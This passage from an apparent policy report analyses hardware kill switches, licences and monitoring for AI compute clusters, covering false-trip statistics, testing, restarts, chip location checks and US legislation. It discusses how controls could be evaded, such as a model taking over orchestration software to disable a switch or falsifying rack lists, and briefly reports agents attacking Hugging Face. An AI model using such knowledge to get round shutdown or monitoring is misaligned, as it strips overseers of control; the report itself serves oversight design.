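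1,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400 = 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

in one day, about three times the EU AI Act's threshold. A stop order can act within seconds, so it makes sense to use both. The operator would send a stop order in an emergency, and if an adversary blocked it, the licence would still expire a few days later.

Losing the key is worse with licences than with stop orders, because the loss could permanently disable every chip that depends on that key. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places. Each additional copy gives a thief another target, so Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key. With stop orders, a lost key causes no immediate disruption, so the operator might discover the loss only in an emergency unless staff regularly send signed test orders.

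The hardest case is an absent operator. If a person has to approve each licence, the cluster can stop because that person is ill or on holiday. Letting a computer renew the licences avoids this, but the hardware then keeps running until somebody intervenes, which is the main weakness of a stop order. A compromise is to let the computer renew short licences for up to a week, after which a person has to confirm that renewals should continue. The computer could also stop renewing them automatically if an independent sensor raises an alarm.

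Guillotine's heartbeats work like very short licences. They can be this short because they travel over dedicated wires within the site and do not depend on the internet or on a person being available. A remote authority could not safely use such short intervals, since even a brief internet fault would stop the whole cluster.

### False trips

Even rare mistakes become frequent in a large cluster. Suppose the reference cluster has one supervisory controller in each of its 1,000 racks, and each controller trips wrongly once in ten years. The cluster then has a false trip every

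10 × 365 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 3.7 days,

or 100 a year. This is tolerable if a false trip stops only one rack. Ordinary faults would already stop a job across the whole cluster about 39 times a day, so the false trips would add less than 1%. But if every trip shut down the whole site and restarting took four hours, the cluster would lose 400 hours a year, or nearly 5% of its working time. The company would be under great pressure to disable such a layer.

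Industrial safety systems often reduce false trips with two-out-of-three voting. Three separate channels, each with its own sensor and logic, monitor the same condition, and the system trips only when at least two agree. If technicians repair a faulty channel within a day, a false trip requires a second channel to fail on the same rack during that day. There are three choices for the first channel to fail and two for the second, so the rate across the cluster is

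1,000 × 3 × 2 ÷ 3,650² = 0.00045 a day,

or one false trip in about six years.

Voting also makes the system more likely to stop when it should. If each channel independently misses 1% of real emergencies, two-out-of-three voting misses about 0.03%, because it fails only when at least two channels miss the same emergency. However, it requires buying and maintaining 3,000 channels instead of 1,000.

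These benefits depend on the channels being independent, as with the administrators. Three channels with the same firmware can all fail from the same bug. If 5% of false trips come from faults that affect all three channels in a rack, the cluster has a false trip about every 73 days instead of every six years. A faulty firmware update could trip every rack at once. Using different hardware and software for each channel reduces this risk, and so does updating the channels on different days.

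A graded response makes a false alarm less disruptive. One vote out of three could prompt an investigation, while two could slow the rack or close its outside connections. The system could reserve a full stop for strong evidence or immediate danger. The drawback is a slower response to a real emergency.

### Separation from normal control

Process plants use the IEC 61511 standard for automatic shutdown systems. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and shutdown valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Perez notes that these systems commonly shut the plant down when they lose power or a signal, although the standard does not require this. The shutdown also has to follow a planned sequence, because stopping a chemical process abruptly can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. Stopping an AI cluster abruptly is less dangerous, but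 it also needs a planned sequence, such as closing the outside connections before giving jobs time to save.

US rules for nuclear power plants require more separation. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* require that a failure in the normal control system leave enough of the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, intact to work. The protection system must also fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or a connection.

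In a data centre, this would rule out relying on one program for both everyday power management and emergency shutdown. A bug or break-in that affected the everyday limits could disable the emergency limits too. A supervisor could still read the management controllers' measurements, but it would also need at least one sensor and one means of stopping the machines that both work independently of those controllers.

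Complete separation may be excessive for a small cluster. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, allows most research and test reactor designs to combine protection and control because these reactors pose little risk to the public, though high-power test reactors may need separate systems. A supervisory layer could follow the same principle, with stricter separation for clusters that can train frontier models.

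### Testing without stopping the cluster

A broken stop switch can go unnoticed for years because nobody normally uses it. Suppose the switch on each rack breaks once in ten years on average, and staff test it once a year. A fault then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so about 5% of the switches are broken at any time. A stop order for the whole reference cluster would leave about 50 racks (3,600 accelerators) running. Monthly tests would reduce this to about four racks.

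Two-out-of-three voting lets staff test the sensors and logic without stopping any work. They send a test signal to one channel and check that it votes to stop. The rack keeps running because the other two channels have not voted to stop. The nuclear criteria likewise require that staff can test channels individually while the reactor is operating.

The system is less reliable during a test because only two channels remain. It is more likely to miss an emergency if both have to agree, or to trip falsely if either can stop the rack. Staff may also forget to return the channel to service, or an attacker may use a test as cover for disabling it. In guidance on reviewing nuclear safety systems, the NRC (1997) therefore asks for an automatic indication when staff have bypassed one. An AI supervisor should receive a similar signal directly from the device, so it does not rely on the data-centre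 company to report the bypass.

These tests do not show that the final switch works. Staff can check a breaker when a rack is already out of service for repairs. A throttle is easier to test. The controls that Ma and Forzani simulated settle within tens of microseconds, so a device could slow a chip for a few milliseconds, measure the effect and restore full speed while losing hardly any work. The test should start with a real signed order, marked as a test, so that it also checks the key and the delivery route.

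### Restarting

The people in charge have to preserve evidence before they can decide whether a restart is safe. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy the logs needed to reconstruct what happened. If there is time, the people in charge should disconnect the model from the network, then copy its memory and logs before turning the machines off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require companies to preserve a model's weights and operating records after a stop order. None of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

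An earlier stop is an example of a conditional restart. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Perez, Anthropic then trained a new filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and access returned in stages until 1 July. The restart depended on evidence that the company had fixed a specific problem, although the order set out no such procedure.

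With supervisory hardware, staff could first check the firmware through attestation and load a copy of the model saved before the incident. They could then run a few racks with restricted network access and compare the racks' behaviour with independent measurements before restarting the rest. If the saved copy might also be dangerous, it should stay offline.

A strict restart rule is expensive after a false trip. Guillotine's seven administrators need three votes to tighten restrictions and five to relax them. If each administrator has a 30% chance of being unreachable at night, there is a 3% chance that too few are available to tighten restrictions and a 35% chance that too few are available to relax them. If the whole reference cluster serves customers, it could lose more than $1 million in revenue for each hour it waits to restart. The administrators could agree in advance to let the staff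 on duty restart a single rack after a confirmed sensor fault, and keep the five-vote rule for larger stops and any unexplained stop.

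## Operation by AI developers, data-centre companies and chip makers

A supervisory layer needs someone to hold its keys and staff to send it commands. AI developers, data-centre companies and chip makers could each do this without waiting for a new law, because they already control much of the equipment. The equipment each one controls depends on where the machines are.

### Who controls the equipment

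Most accelerators are in one of four settings. In a hyperscale cloud, a very large company such as Amazon or Google rents out computing from sites it mostly runs itself. In a rented GPU cloud, or neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in accelerators rents them out, often from buildings it leases. At a colocation site, a landlord provides space, power and cooling for servers the customer owns. In an on-premises cluster, the AI developer owns the servers and runs the building.

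| Equipment | Hyperscale cloud | Rented GPU cloud | Colocation site | On-premises cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Chip maker signs it, cloud company installs it | Chip maker signs it, cloud company installs it | Chip maker signs it, customer installs it | Chip maker signs it, developer installs it |
| Server board | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer | Developer |
| Network | Cloud company | Cloud company | Customer in its own area, landlord and telecoms companies outside it | Developer |
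| Power | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Landlord | Developer |
| Doors | Cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Landlord for the building, customer for its cage | Developer |

These are the usual arrangements, but individual contracts differ. A supervisory layer inside the chip needs the chip maker's help in every setting. Google designs its own TPUs and runs the cloud that uses them, so it is both the chip maker and the data-centre company.

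An AI developer that rents its machines cannot fit a different network card or put a relay on the power supply. It can end its jobs and give up the machines, but only through the cloud company's software. It could operate a supervisory layer at every point outside the chip only if it had its own cluster or used one that a cloud company built to its specification.

The colocation landlord gets little attention in the literature. It can shut down a cluster without owning any of the computers, because it controls the breakers and usually the generators. It also has its own guards, who do not work for the customer. It would know almost nothing about the computation, so it would have to act on someone else's order.

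### AI developers

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made the best-known call for a developer to build such a layer, in a 2025 keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara. Ho argued that today's safety work is mostly in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can shut the models down. Ho called the models "really devious" and wanted to make sure that a shutdown would work, but did not claim that it would fail.

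The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* reports that Ho proposed building real-time kill switches into each cluster's orchestration fabric, the system that assigns jobs to machines and coordinates them. Chips would measure their own activity to detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use. Protected areas in the processors would enforce rules on the model's behaviour. Ho also wanted monitoring to be a permanent hardware feature, whereas chip designers have so far treated performance counters as a debugging tool.

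Most of the design is undecided. In most clusters, orchestration is ordinary software. A kill switch there could stop one job quickly without affecting the others, but a model that took over the orchestration software could disable the switch. To meet Ho's standard, the switch would need separate hardware and keys, for instance on the network cards. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* presents the ideas as measures that OpenAI put forward, but they come from a keynote, which does not commit the company to adopting them.

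No AI developer appears to have announced a switch of this kind. The closest controls in use are Anthropic's caps on outgoing data and OpenAI's blocking of unapproved connections, which restrict what leaves a site but do not stop an accelerator.

OpenAI has since worked with Broadcom to develop Jalapeño, an accelerator for running models, and could build a stop circuit into it. OpenAI reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Petrie and Aarne allowed 1 to 4 years for changing all the leading accelerator designs, so a developer with its own chip could probably add a stop circuit to its next generation sooner. OpenAI also used its own models to speed up the design work. If models help design a circuit meant to restrain them, people or tools that do not depend on those models should check it.

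Developers know more about a suspect job than anyone else. They know its purpose, can test the model and read its outputs, and can stop their own training run without breaking a contract. Even so, OpenAI took four days in July 2026 to discover that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Their incentives are mixed. Stopping a reference cluster that serves customers would cost about $28 million a day. But a developer whose model attacks someone can expect lawsuits and may lose customers, so it has good reason to stop an attack it knows about. The incentive to intervene is probably weakest when a training run looks slightly worrying and a competitor is ahead.

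A developer can use the layer to restrain its models but not itself. The developer could give the keys to staff who do not report to the team running the job, and some of the votes to people outside the company. But management could still have technicians bypass the hardware unless the outsiders can also inspect it.

### Data-centre companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies should act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They would secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against customers who break them. A cloud company could do much of this without reading its customers' data. The information it already has can indicate whether a job is large-scale training or the use of a finished model, and how much computation the job has used.

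Parts of these roles already exist for other reasons. Cloud companies record who rents which machines for billing. Amazon's Nitro cards can stop a customer's server. Export controls give sellers and cloud companies a reason to check who their customers are. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules meant to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

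Cloud companies have information about their customers that chip monitoring doesn't provide. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its location is the same in both cases. The cloud company at least knows who signed the contract, although a shell company can hide the real customer.

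A cloud company can turn off servers within seconds, but it takes longer to decide whether to do so. If it detects traffic that looks like undeclared training, it may still have to ask the customer what the job is, and confidential computing leaves it with even less evidence.

A data-centre company's main advantage over a developer as operator is that it is separate from the tenant it restrains, though this separation is often incomplete. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google also trains frontier models in its own data centres, where a supervisory layer run by Google would give outsiders no independent protection. A neocloud may earn most of its income from one or two tenants, and could hardly afford to stop them on a suspicion.

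### Facilities staff and computing staff

Even within one company, the staff who know what a rack is doing usually can't cut its power. Computing staff run the servers, management controllers, network and job scheduler, while facilities staff run the breakers, generators, cooling and doors. Facilities plans show racks and circuits but not which jobs are running on them.

An order to cut power to one job needs an up-to-date list of the racks that job is using. A job running across the whole reference cluster might stop 39 times a day and move to a spare machine after some of those stops, so an hour-old list could miss one or two changes (39 ÷ 24 ≈ 1.6). NVIDIA's Mission Control already exchanges information between the job scheduler and the building's systems, but a model that had taken over the scheduler could falsify the list. In that case, it would be safer to cut power to the whole hall.

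The division between facilities staff and computing staff is also a safeguard. If the facilities staff hold the last-resort switch and receive signed orders over their own line, an attacker who has taken over the computing side cannot block those orders. The two groups would have to practise the procedure together, particularly the restart. At a colocation site they work for different companies, so a contract has to oblige the landlord to act on the orders.

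### What Fleet Intelligence reads

NVIDIA is the leading example of a chip maker in this role. Its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, was announced in 2025 as optional and is now free of charge. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs (about 1.4 reference clusters).

To use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth and errors, the state of the network, and the driver and firmware versions. It does not read the model. It sends the readings to a service that NVIDIA runs, which displays them on a dashboard and warns the customer about faults. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

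The service also checks each GPU's integrity by attestation once a day or on request, and an NVIDIA server returns a pass or a fail. This works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation. For an H100, the service has to rely on reports from software that the host server's owner controls.

Fleet Intelligence cannot limit or stop a GPU. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* describes the program as read-only, and no command in *Usage*, NVIDIA's manual for administrators, changes how a GPU runs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that NVIDIA could not switch off smuggled GPUs even if it found them through the service. NVIDIA could still refuse to sell the customer more chips, and the data might help it trace how the GPUs reached the customer.

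A customer's administrator can, however, halt the Fleet Intelligence agent with one command and delete its credentials with another, after which it sends nothing until someone enrols it again. The agent's source code is public, so customers can check what it collects. A dishonest customer could also write a version that sends invented power readings, but could not forge the GPU's signature. Because customers can switch it off, the service is useful for monitoring those who cooperate but is not a supervisory layer.

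A single agent that stops reporting is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The reference cluster would have 18,000 agents, one for each tray. At the hardware failure rates reported for IBM, 12 to 30 trays would fail every day, and some of their agents would stop reporting. If all the agents at a site stopped reporting at once and did not resume, NVIDIA would have a much better reason to send someone to look.

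### How location is estimated

Customers assign each server to a "compute zone", such as a country or a data centre, when they enrol it or later on the dashboard, so the label's reliability depends on the person who enters it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software can also infer a server's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services do.

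Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the more secure form of this method. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip's reply proves its identity cryptographically. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

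200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, whereas a chip in a Singapore data centre might need one or two. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive early. In case the owner had built a radio link, a cautious inspector would assume a signal speed of 300 kilometres per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in air, when calculating the chip's maximum distance. To fake a permitted location, a smuggler would need a harder method, such as extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another device there.

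Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that puts the accuracy of the location estimate at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal covers that distance both ways in about 0.3 milliseconds, so even small delays in a router affect the estimate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. The estimate also does not reveal who is using the chip.

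CSET compared delay measurements with physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software and other forms of geolocation. Tavenner interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. Inventory software was not secure enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

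By these criteria, Fleet Intelligence would have to rely on measured delays and signed replies, and ignore the zones that customers enter. It could probably do this for older chips too, since the H100 already contains the necessary keys and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

### What the November 2026 requirement changes

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement is meant to let these companies confirm the identity and location of their GPUs during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

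For these companies, the once-optional service becomes a condition of buying. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

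According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. It is also unclear whether BIS will get the data outside audits.

The requirement exempts American clouds and companies that buy accelerators for their own use. Smugglers often avoid the cloud business. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a shell company in a third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the number that Fleet Intelligence is known to cover. A shell company would never install the agent, so to catch it NVIDIA would have to register every chip it sells and investigate those that never report.

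### The 2025 dispute over kill switches

NVIDIA could build a stop function into its firmware or silicon, but it has publicly rejected the idea. In summer 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the company about possible backdoors (hidden ways to access or control its chips). Transformer suggests that an American bill on tracking chips had fuelled their concern. The authorities published no technical proof, and a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) compared the accusation to hearsay in American stories about Chinese backdoors. But NVIDIA would find it hard to disprove the accusation, because customers cannot easily inspect its firmware and have to trust the updates it signs.

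NVIDIA replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips have any of these and argues that they never should. Its GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attacker who gained control of a built-in switch could do enormous harm. The owner could not remove the switch, and a flaw in it would be permanent. NVIDIA compares building in such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

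Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government was to keep copies of the keys so that it could read messages when authorised. Researchers found serious flaws, and the scheme damaged users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze discovered in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This is also a warning for designers of supervisory hardware, because the flaw let the supervised party escape supervision.

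NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a stop order that someone with one key could send to every chip in the world. Licences carry a comparable danger if the signing key is lost. The objection is weaker where it treats every built-in control as a secret backdoor, since Petrie's off-switch design is public and its circuits hold no secret that an attacker could extract. A rule could also cover only large data-centre accelerators and leave out the chips in scanners and cars.

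Most advocates of chip tracking have avoided defending kill switches. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the tracking bill and points to a clause saying the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Transformer notes that checking location by measuring delays needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. These replies answer the objection to location checks but leave NVIDIA's case against remote shutdown largely unanswered. They also may not reassure foreign buyers, who might choose Huawei's chips if they distrust any American monitoring.

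NVIDIA accepted some monitoring in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that the company acknowledged it was technically feasible to send limited data on location and configuration. NVIDIA defended optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. A neocloud that has to install Fleet Intelligence to buy NVIDIA's chips still knows about the software, but its consent means less than when the service was optional.

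Some designs fall between removable software and a hardwired switch. A comment on Schneier on Security quotes the security company Absolute, which advertises tracking technology in the firmware of more than 600 million devices. Customers choose whether to activate it, but once activated, it is supposed to survive a hard drive replacement or a firmware update. An accelerator could have a similar function that the buyer agrees to at purchase and cannot later remove.

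NVIDIA would be reluctant to operate anything stronger. It can monitor customers in many countries, but it can tell only whether a chip is healthy, not what the chip is working on, and it depends on owners to install its firmware. It is not fully independent of its customers, since it has invested in some of them and runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. The American government can penalise it for diverted chips, while foreign governments may exclude it for monitoring chips in their countries.

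### Outages, privacy and cost

Any of these operators would need contracts that settle in advance who pays for a stop. Cloud contracts commonly promise a minimum share of working time and give credits against the bill if the company misses it. If the promise is 99.5%, a 30-day month allows

720 × 0.005 = 3.6 hours of outage.

A single false trip that stopped a whole site for a four-hour restart would break the promise. The tenant's losses could be far larger than the credits. At $28 million a day, a tenant that used the reference cluster to serve its own customers would lose about $4.7 million in four hours.

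False trips that stop a single rack are cheap enough to insure. If the reference cluster had 100 a year and each stopped a rack for four hours, the lost revenue would be about

100 × 4 × $28 million ÷ (24 × 1,000) = $470,000 a year,

out of about $10 billion. The figure assumes that each rack serves customers separately. A rack that belongs to a large training job would interrupt the whole job.

The contract should also distinguish between reasons for stopping. If the tenant has broken the rules, it should bear its own losses. If the layer malfunctions, its operator should pay, because it chooses and maintains the equipment. A reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary is harder to settle. The operator would hesitate to act without certainty if it had to pay in full, but tenants would bear the losses from its caution if it paid nothing. A shared insurance fund, with a fixed payment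 per hour, would be a workable compromise.

Another problem for a chip maker is that it often has no contract with the people it would affect. Tavenner notes that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. A cloud company may then rent it to someone else. Permission to monitor or stop the chip, and any limit on liability, would have to appear in every contract along this chain.

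Tenants also need to know who receives the readings. Power and utilisation data can reveal when a company is training a large model or how busy its service is. Fleet Intelligence sends this kind of data to NVIDIA, whose cloud service competes with some of the companies that have to use Fleet Intelligence. A contract could restrict the data to maintenance and export audits, and keep it from NVIDIA's sales and cloud staff. A rule should also set how long the data is kept, so that a company under investigation by an auditor cannot shorten the period.

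Monitoring costs little. NVIDIA does not charge for Fleet Intelligence, although customers have to install and maintain the agent. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system of delay measurements would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over only the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, that would be $25 to $125 per GPU a year, which is negligible compared with the price of an accelerator.

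Hardware that can stop machines costs more, and its buyer may not be the party it protects. A cloud company that raised its prices by 5% to pay for supervisory network cards would lose tenants to competitors without them, even if everyone would be safer with the cards. A developer that wants protection from its own models could pay its cloud company for the extra equipment. A tenant that the equipment is meant to restrain has no reason to pay, so the cost would have to fall on all cloud companies equally or on whoever demands the supervision.

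## Operation by governments or by several parties jointly

Unlike any single company, a government can require every cloud company to install the same supervisory hardware, so that none loses tenants by going first. It can also combine records from several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Each provider would have seen only small jobs, but a regulator that could link the accounts could have added them up.

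So far, governments have stopped AI models by giving orders to companies. Supervisory hardware that governments could operate directly, alone or jointly, is still a proposal.

### Four public roles

Public control of AI involves setting a standard for which models and training runs are acceptable, inspecting companies to check whether they meet it, holding a veto over particular models or runs, and operating the switch that enforces a veto on the machines.

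Proposals often treat the right to order a stop and control of the equipment that performs it as a single power. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate rule-setting, enforcement and verification, which they compare to writing a tax code, withholding tax from wages and auditing accounts. A federal framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) separates standards, assurance and emergency intervention. Neither distinguishes the right to order a stop from control of the equipment. The distinction matters for supervisory hardware because an official with full legal power to stop a training run may have no means of doing so, and a technician with the keys can stop it without any legal power.

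Dividing the roles also limits abuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its member states, but it cannot disable a reactor remotely. Under ARI's framework, the government could go beyond its published standards only to address an imminent threat that those standards had not kept up with, and courts would promptly review its actions.

The body that sets the standard also needs some influence over the hardware. A fixed limit on operations becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with fewer resources than before. If the limit is in a device's firmware, each adjustment requires a signed update, so whoever signs the updates can change the standard.

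### A shutdown without government hardware

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department caused two frontier models to be withdrawn without intervening in the hardware they ran on. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on government access to new models before their release. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the final text cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the department used export controls to order the suspension of foreigners' access to the two models, which led Anthropic to withdraw both for all users.

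The department held the veto and Anthropic operated the switch, but the standard for a veto was much less clear. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria".

The order worked because Anthropic is an American company that controlled its own service and complied. Compliance was easy to check because any customer could see whether the models still responded. With a training run or a model that a company uses only internally, officials outside the building cannot tell whether the accelerators have stopped, so they would need a meter, a network tap or an inspector on site. A legal order also achieves little if the company has lost control of the model or is in another country. Supervisory hardware could help in all these cases, but it would not have made the June order more precise,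 because no device in a rack can determine a user's nationality.

### Laws and bills

The main proposals in the US Congress would mostly extend this arrangement, in which the government gives the order and the developer carries it out.

| Proposal | Hardware requirement | Who could order a stop | Who would carry it out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported chips | Nobody | Nobody | Introduced in May 2025, still a bill in March 2026 |
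| AI Kill Switch Act | None announced | Department of Homeland Security | Developer | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | None announced | Commerce Department | Developer | Revised bill, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | None announced | Commerce Department | Developer | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | None announced | Commerce Department | Developer | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

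The Chip Security Act is the only one aimed at hardware. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members from both parties introduced a version there a week later. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would require the Commerce Secretary to issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, exporters would have 180 days to add location checks and would have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip. Stronger protections could follow in later phases. The bill would not give anyone an off switch. NVIDIA's new rule that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence already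 achieves part of what the bill is meant to do, without a law.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to requiring a supervisory layer. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. Homeland Security could order them to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. A developer could presumably meet this duty with ordinary software, which a model might disable. Requiring these controls to work even when the cluster's software is compromised would close that gap without prescribing a design.

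According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the other three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

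Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, which the June order could not have done. The evaluators would serve as inspectors, and the Commerce Secretary would hold the veto. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses serious and immediate danger. That authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

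One provision of the SAFE AI Act could create demand for supervisory hardware. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within limits on the inputs to frontier AI development. Computing power is probably the easiest input to measure. CAISI could start with billing records and electricity meters. But a company with a strong reason to exceed its limit might falsify its records, and CAISI would then want a measurement the company could not alter.

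The penalties in these bills have to be large to deter violations. The July version set a maximum of $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). That is about a third of the $28 million a day that the reference cluster could earn from customers, so a company might choose to pay rather than comply. The threat of criminal charges for wilful violations is probably a stronger deterrent. The July version also gave developers an expedited hearing at which the government had to justify its order, followed by review in court.

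European and Chinese law also leave the provider in control of shutting a system down. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices. The European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it. None of these rules requires separate hardware.

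### Domestic, bilateral and treaty use

Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms also rates how well each one suits different political settings. The table lists those that fit each setting best.

| Setting | Available now or soon | Still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud records, workload classification, customer identity checks, licensing based on reports | Proof of what ran inside a protected environment, licensing enforced by hardware |
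| Agreement between two states | Location checks by software, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, attestation with commercial hardware | Attestation that can resist a state, remote disablement |
| Treaty among many states | Physical inspection, controls on chipmaking equipment | Operation counters in the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, approval by several parties |

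A domestic regulator can already do a lot, because it can punish companies that lie to it. States that sign a treaty have no such authority over one another, so they need evidence that holds up even when the other party is trying to deceive them. Most of the mechanisms for producing it don't exist yet. In one of these, proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals with a list of the data used, and inspectors replay parts of the run to confirm that training on that data turns one copy into the next. Nobody has a version that is both provably secure and fast enough for frontier training.

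Unlike the other methods, physical inspection needs no new technology, so a treaty could rely on it until the electronics are ready. But inspectors can't watch every site all the time, and even when they are on site they may not know what the machines are computing. An early treaty could therefore enforce simple conditions, such as keeping certain racks disconnected, much more reliably than a limit on the size of training runs.

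There may not be enough time to put the treaty mechanisms in place. They depend on persuading a few chip makers to change their designs, and Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing could become too dispersed for this by about 2032, or 2036 on more optimistic assumptions. The paper estimates that developing and spreading the mechanisms would take 6 to 8 years or more. If work began in January 2027, they would be ready between 2033 and 2035, which is too late if manufacturing disperses by 2032. At the faster rate of chip replacement seen in 2025, the process could take 3 to 7 years, but only if the design work went well.

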